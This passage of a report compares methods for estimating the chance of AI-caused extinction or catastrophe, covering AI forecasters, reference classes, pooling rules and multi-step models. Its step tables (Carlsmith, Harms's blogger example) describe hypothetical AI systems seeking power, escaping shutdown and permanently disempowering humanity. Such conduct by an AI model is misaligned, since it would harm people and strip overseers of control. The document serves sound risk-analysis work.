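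Even that benefit gives people little reason to change their behaviour. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and everyone else sees none. Under the Ramsey rule with γ = 1, this person should plan to reduce the ratio of their spending in ten years to their spending today by only 10%. A few people making such a small change would hardly affect the bond market. Low rates are therefore evidence that most wealthy savers don't expect extinction soon, but poor evidence that the minority who do are wrong.

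### How accurate AI forecasters have become

An AI forecaster usually consists of a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude and a program that guides it through a long research process. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes asking one for the chance that the US rate of respiratory infections will halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, the system consulted 212 sources and answered 7%. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is impressive, but we can't check the forecasts against the outcome until 2040.

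Questions with known answers provide better evidence. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, this means their scores were statistically indistinguishable. He also reports that on 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He still compares the contest results to exhibition matches.

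de Neufville thinks the main advantage of AI forecasters is that they can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour, so they can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit base rates. That is less helpful for AI catastrophe, where the difficulty is that the base rates disagree or don't apply.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe in the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). At launch it used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web, chooses its own sources and gives probabilities with a short rationale (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported the first medians, which use the same 10% threshold for deaths as this report.

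| Deadline | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' forecasts for AI catastrophe imply a yearly chance of about 0.11% until the end of 2030, 0.29% from then until 2050, and 0.14% for the rest of the century. The forecast yearly risk is therefore highest between 2030 and 2050.

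For 2050, the models' 6% for AI catastrophe is three times the 2% that the institute's panel of human experts gave a few months earlier. The panel put catastrophe from any cause at 4.2%. Subtracting the AI figure from each total leaves about 2.5% for all other causes in the models' forecasts and 2.2% in the experts'. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the two sets of forecasts seem to differ mainly on AI.

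Four models from two companies are a small sample. Opus 5 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1.5%, while GPT-6 Astra put it at 7.5%. For the median to be 6%, the other two estimates must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. All four models can find published estimates of AI risk on the web, including the expert panel's. Their estimates were higher than the panel's, so they didn't simply copy it, but they may have given more weight to other people's estimates.

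### Kauk's survey of 241 models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked a different question of far more models. He took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It asked for the probability, with no deadline, that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In November 2026 he asked it five times of each of 241 models from 33 developers, none with web access. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of them gave between 3.5% and 15.8%.

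The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' much narrower range probably comes from averaging what people have written, and is further shaped by the training developers use to make models behave as they want. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. The survey question and its published results may also have been in their training data. An earlier survey of AI researchers in 2022 had produced a widely quoted median of exactly 10% for a similar question.

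Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates, though it raised the upper end of their uncertainty ranges. If they had worked out the probability from arguments, more reasoning would probably have made a larger difference. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This fits less well with simple repetition. Kauk suggests that capable models might understand something about their own abilities, but he says his data don't show this. Capable models might also have absorbed more of the writing by people who worry about AI.

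Adding more models helps little if they share the same errors. When the errors of any two forecasters have correlation c, averaging n forecasters is as good as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. If c is 0.5, Kauk's 241 models are equivalent to about two independent forecasters, and AIRO's four are equivalent to 1.6.

### Whether forecasting skill carries over

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how quickly AI forecasters become less successful as questions become less like the ones they have been tested on. He considers three kinds of question, all relevant to AI catastrophe.

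Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens. About a year earlier, AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. AIRO relies on conditional forecasts to estimate how AI progress affects risk. Its models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high on the condition that AI improved faster over the next six months than the models had forecast. The models' record on ordinary questions is weak support for that factor.

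Causal questions are harder still, because they ask what difference an action would make. If strict AI laws tend to follow frightening accidents, for example, catastrophe might be more likely in worlds with strict laws even if the laws reduce the danger. The institute is testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game where, unlike in the real world, researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

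The third kind concerns AI progress, where Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have both been too cautious every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The forecasters in AIRO may also be too cautious about progress, which would make their estimates too low if faster progress is more dangerous.

An AI catastrophe by 2100 is also far rarer and more distant than the events in ForecastBench, and contests hardly penalise errors about very small probabilities. The test scores support Kauk's results even less, since his models did no research and many are much weaker than the leading forecasters. Similarly, bond investors soon find out whether they were right about inflation or central banks, but they have never had feedback about extinction.

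Researchers could check how much AI forecasters depend on human opinion by hiding all published estimates of AI risk from them. Kauk suggests withholding such estimates from training data, and AIRO's web searches would need the same filter. If the models still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at about 6%, their forecasts would deserve more weight as independent evidence. Until someone runs this test, a person who has already taken account of human experts should adjust their estimate only slightly towards AIRO's numbers.

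## Combining outside views with each other and with arguments about AI

Outside-view estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction range from a few thousandths of a per cent to several per cent, and arguments about AI lead to other estimates. Combining them into one estimate requires a rule, and rules that all look reasonable can give answers that differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Averaging three reference classes

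Freitas-Groff calculated several extinction rates for the first fifty years after advanced AI arrives, including 6.69% based on species displaced by more capable ones and 3.94% based on feared inventions. Another rate, 0.0054%, is based on known threats whose chance of wiping out humanity researchers have estimated from data, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. He included this class because people say AI could also cause extinction, and because low rates may show how hard it is for anything to kill everyone. He expects the rate to be too low for AI, since something with goals, unlike an asteroid, could set out to kill the last survivors.

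Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives these classes weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. Freitas-Groff himself gave the most weight to displaced species.

| Class | Weight | Rate | Weight × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats | 50% | 0.0054% | 0.003% |
| Feared inventions | 30% | 3.94% | 1.18% |
| Displaced species | 20% | 6.69% | 1.34% |
| Arithmetic mean | | | 2.5% |

The usual alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. It converts each rate to odds, raises the odds to the power of the weight, and multiplies the results:

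0.000054^0.5 × 0.0410^0.3 × 0.0717^0.2 = 0.00166

Those odds are a probability of 0.17%, which is 15 times lower than the arithmetic mean.

The class with the lowest rate causes most of the difference between the arithmetic and geometric means. Freitas-Groff also gives a geometric mean of 0.00037% for the known threats themselves. Using that in place of 0.0054% leaves the arithmetic mean across classes at 2.5% but cuts the geometric mean across classes to 0.04%. A single class with a rate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next lowest estimate.

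### When each average is right

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows, for a range of rules, that the correct way to combine probabilities depends on what they represent. The arithmetic mean is exact when one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. For example, a wild mushroom might belong to either of two species that look alike, one that kills 40% of the people who eat it and one that kills one in a million. If the two are equally likely, eating the mushroom carries a 20% chance of death. The geometric mean of the odds would give 0.08%, which is far too low.

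The geometric mean is exact in more unusual conditions. Suppose two sources start at even odds on a question, and each has independent evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1. Both are overconfident and report 16 to 1. The correct combined odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which equals the geometric mean of the two reports. Tammet and colleagues find that the geometric mean is also exact when both reports repeat the same evidence.

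This method has a good record with human forecasters. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that it takes experts seriously when they give very low probabilities, and that it typically does better than the arithmetic mean on real data. An expert who says 0.1% when everyone else says 10% may well know something the others don't. But the low rate of extinction from asteroids doesn't reflect knowledge about AI. It is a good guide to AI risk only if AI resembles an asteroid in the ways that matter. Reference classes are therefore more like the two species of mushroom, and the arithmetic mean seems the better default for them.

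Not everyone accepts the geometric mean, even for combining experts' estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who say 10% and 1%, and a reader who has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds is 3.2%. For the AI specialists' 12% and the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, the arithmetic mean is 7.1% and the geometric mean of the odds is 5.2%. The choice matters much less here than for the reference classes, because the estimates are within a factor of ten of each other.

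### The pooled result of Freitas-Groff's exercise

Freitas-Groff's pooled priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Their arithmetic mean is about 4% and their geometric mean is about 0.03%, so the two averages differ even more than those in the example above.

His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%, with an arithmetic mean of 16% and a geometric mean of 26%. The 26% looks wrong because species, the most heavily weighted of his four classes, must have at least a quarter of the weight, and its geometric mean of 0.014% would keep the overall geometric mean below 12%. His corresponding figure for the first ten years is 0.8%.

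The 16% is also hard to interpret because it is a share, not a probability. It could mean that AI will certainly run about a sixth of the economy, or that there is about a one in six chance that it will run everything. Only the second resembles disempowerment, and even then people might still be directing the AI. Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, should fall between his range for extinction and his range for control. That is plausible, but it allows almost any estimate short of near certainty.

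An extinction risk in the single digits or low double digits of percent fits his reference classes easily, but he thinks a much higher estimate requires relying almost entirely on what humans did to large mammals.

### How doubt about the class limits the prior

In the example, displaced species have a 20% chance of being the right comparison, so they add a fifth of 6.69%, or 1.3 percentage points, to the prior. They add that much even if the rates for the other two classes are zero. Someone who wants a prior below 0.1% must therefore give displaced species less than a 1.5% chance of being the right comparison. That is a lot of confidence, given how little agreement there is about how to choose a reference class.

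The same reasoning also limits how high a prior can be, though much less tightly. Anyone who gives the class of known threats a 50% weight can't have a prior much above 50%, however high the probabilities from the other classes are.

If every proposed class automatically got a substantial weight, people could push the prior up just by thinking of a frightening enough class. A class that someone picked for its outcomes, or whose cases share no cause with AI, should get very little weight. The prior also depends on the rate within each class. The 6.69% is an average of estimates that run from zero to 67%. Someone who thinks that only the 34% loss of large mammals is relevant, and gives it the same 20% weight, gets 6.8 percentage points from this class instead of 1.3.

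### The same evidence applied to both priors

If the arguments about AI have a Bayes factor of 10, they multiply the odds by 10, which raises the arithmetic prior from 2.5% to 21% and the geometric prior from 0.17% to 1.6%. Two people who agree on all three reference classes, their weights and the strength of every argument about AI can therefore reach probabilities that differ by a factor of 13 because they averaged differently. The person who started at 0.17% would need a Bayes factor of about 155 to reach 21%.

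In most sciences, a poor prior does little harm because later evidence corrects it. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) point out that evidence about existential risk is sparse, so the prior matters disproportionately.

One standard objection to the arithmetic mean is that the result depends on whether people average before or after accounting for new evidence. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) traces this objection to 1975. Applying the factor of 10 to each class separately gives 0.054%, 29% and 42%, whose weighted mean is 17%, whereas averaging first gives 21%. The geometric mean gives 1.6% in either order.

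This objection can be answered for reference classes. If the evidence is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming, it is also more likely if AI belongs to a dangerous class than if it belongs to a safe one. The evidence should therefore change the weights on the classes from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 41%, 33% and 26%. With these weights, the mean of the three updated rates is 21%, the same as before, rather than the 17% that results from updating the rates but not the weights.

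### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster may also have an argument that leads directly to a probability. To allow for the chance that it is flawed, Ord and colleagues write the total risk as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The argument itself supplies only P(X | A).

Suppose someone is 95% sure that an argument putting the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million is sound. If it isn't, they would fall back on the prior of 2.5%. Their overall estimate is then about 0.13%, or 1 in 800. Lowering the one-in-a-million figure would barely change this estimate. A second argument would lower it further, provided it didn't share the flaws of the first.

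Ord and colleagues collect some evidence on how often careful work goes wrong. One estimate, based on a statistical model, is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in calculation from inadequate models and inadequate theories. Arguments about AI involve little calculation, so they are most likely to go wrong in the theory, for example by assuming that it makes sense to describe a future AI system as having a fixed goal. Nobody has measured how often theories like that fail, but the rate is surely higher than the rate of retractions.

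The formula works the same way for very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, and the person making it would otherwise estimate 5%. To reach 95% overall, they must be about 96% sure that the argument is sound. If they are 80% sure, their overall estimate should be about 80%.

Some people do claim that much confidence. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends the pessimism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the result of many years of looking for solutions without finding any. But he thinks a non-expert who becomes equally pessimistic just from reading the book is making an error. This seems right, and it makes the authors' confidence harder to use as evidence, because a reader can check the argument but not the years of failed attempts.

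### Models that multiply steps

Many inside views divide the path to catastrophe into steps. In the best-known one, Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People are able to build AI that can plan, understand its situation and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
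| Making it safe is much harder than making something that merely looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

People who break a risk into the same steps can find out where they disagree, but their estimates may still be far apart. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified flu viruses would cause a pandemic. Each was the chance of a laboratory infection multiplied by the chance that safety measures would then fail to contain it, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

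In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that when catastrophe requires several steps and we are uncertain how likely each one is, worlds with very low risk will be more common than the central estimate suggests. This is correct, but it doesn't lower the probability of catastrophe. Suppose there are two steps, and each independently has a chance of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four worlds have a risk below 10%, but the average is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%, so someone who doesn't know which world they live in should estimate 25%. If we instead list the steps needed for survival, the effect reverses and most worlds look very dangerous.

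### Whether multiplying steps gives answers that are too low

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, which made his overall chance about 2%. Yudkowsky wrote *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* after Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%.

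Yudkowsky thinks that such estimates usually go wrong because people don't really imagine that the earlier stages have happened. If Trump had already got through four stages, Silver's picture of the voters would have been wrong, so the remaining stages should look much easier. He also thinks people overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid giving individual stages extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by adding stages.

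Estimating the chance of each stage without supposing that the earlier stages have happened can make the total much too low. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. A catastrophe requires three failures, each with a 90% chance if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Taken alone, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But the first failure is strong evidence that control is hard, which raises the chance of the second to 82%, and the chance of the third after that to 89%. The actual probability of catastrophe is therefore 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

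Harms applies the criticism to a blogger who put the chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The blogger multiplied five probabilities: 90% that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that they can then defeat humanity. He knew about the fallacy and said that he had assumed the earlier failures at each step. Harms answers that he may not have actually done so. If ordinary training has failed, for instance, alignment is probably harder than the blogger thought, and better methods are less likely to work. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 50%, and the chance that nobody shuts the systems down from 40% to 60%, would bring the overall estimate to 6.5%.

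The blogger had also appealed to the outside view at each step to justify moderate probabilities. Harms shows where this can lead by splitting the next century into a hundred one-year steps. If surviving each year seems about 99% likely, the chance that AI kills everyone within the century comes out at about 63%.

This example also shows that the bias can run upwards. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* makes the general point that listing alternative routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability. If there are ten independent routes to catastrophe and each has a 1% chance, the total is just under 10%. Someone who thinks 1% is overconfident and assigns 5% to each route gets a total of about 40%.

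Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, and forecasters who refuse to do it can still make errors. A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes a former Good Judgment Project participant who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. The risk of error is greatest when one unknown fact, such as how hard AI is to control, affects many steps at once. A forecaster can reduce this risk by estimating the whole chain separately for a world where control is hard and one where it is easy, then averaging the two results.

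### Merging the two kinds of evidence without counting anything twice

In 2023 researchers turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model using Analytica, a modelling program. They also wanted to include outside views, such as the record of past predictions of doom, but found no deep way to combine these with the argument. Instead, users rate how strongly the outside views support predicting a catastrophe and choose how much weight to give them.

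Choosing weights in this way is less arbitrary than it sounds, because it amounts to using Ord and colleagues' formula. The weight on Carlsmith's argument is the chance that it is sound, and the outside view is the fallback if it is not. Someone who gives Carlsmith's 5% a weight of 60% gets 4.0% if the fallback is 2.5%, and 3.1% if it is 0.17%. The choice between arithmetic and geometric means therefore hardly matters here, although it made a thirteenfold difference when the arguments supplied a Bayes factor. The 4.0% and 3.1% totals are only rough, because Carlsmith's outcome is broader than extinction.

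A Bayes factor is appropriate when the argument is evidence to add to a starting point, and a weighted average when the argument already yields a complete estimate that reflects whatever base rates its author had in mind. Using both methods on the same argument would count it twice.

Opinions are especially easy to count twice. If two groups start from the same prior and then find completely separate evidence, Tammet and colleagues show that the correct combination multiplies their odds and divides once by the prior odds. Suppose that superforecasters and AI specialists had both started at 1% in 2022:

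0.0218 × 0.136 ÷ 0.0101 = 0.29

These odds give a probability of 23%, which is higher than either group's own estimate because the calculation assumes that each group had separate reasons to go above 1%. In fact, the groups had read many of the same arguments, so 23% would be far too high.

Reference classes can overlap with the arguments in the same way. The prior in the worked example already includes the fate of species that met more capable rivals, and that comparison is also one of the main reasons people find the case for AI catastrophe persuasive. If someone's Bayes factor of 10 includes a factor of 2 from that comparison, only the remaining factor of 5 is new, and it raises the 2.5% prior to 11% instead of 21%.
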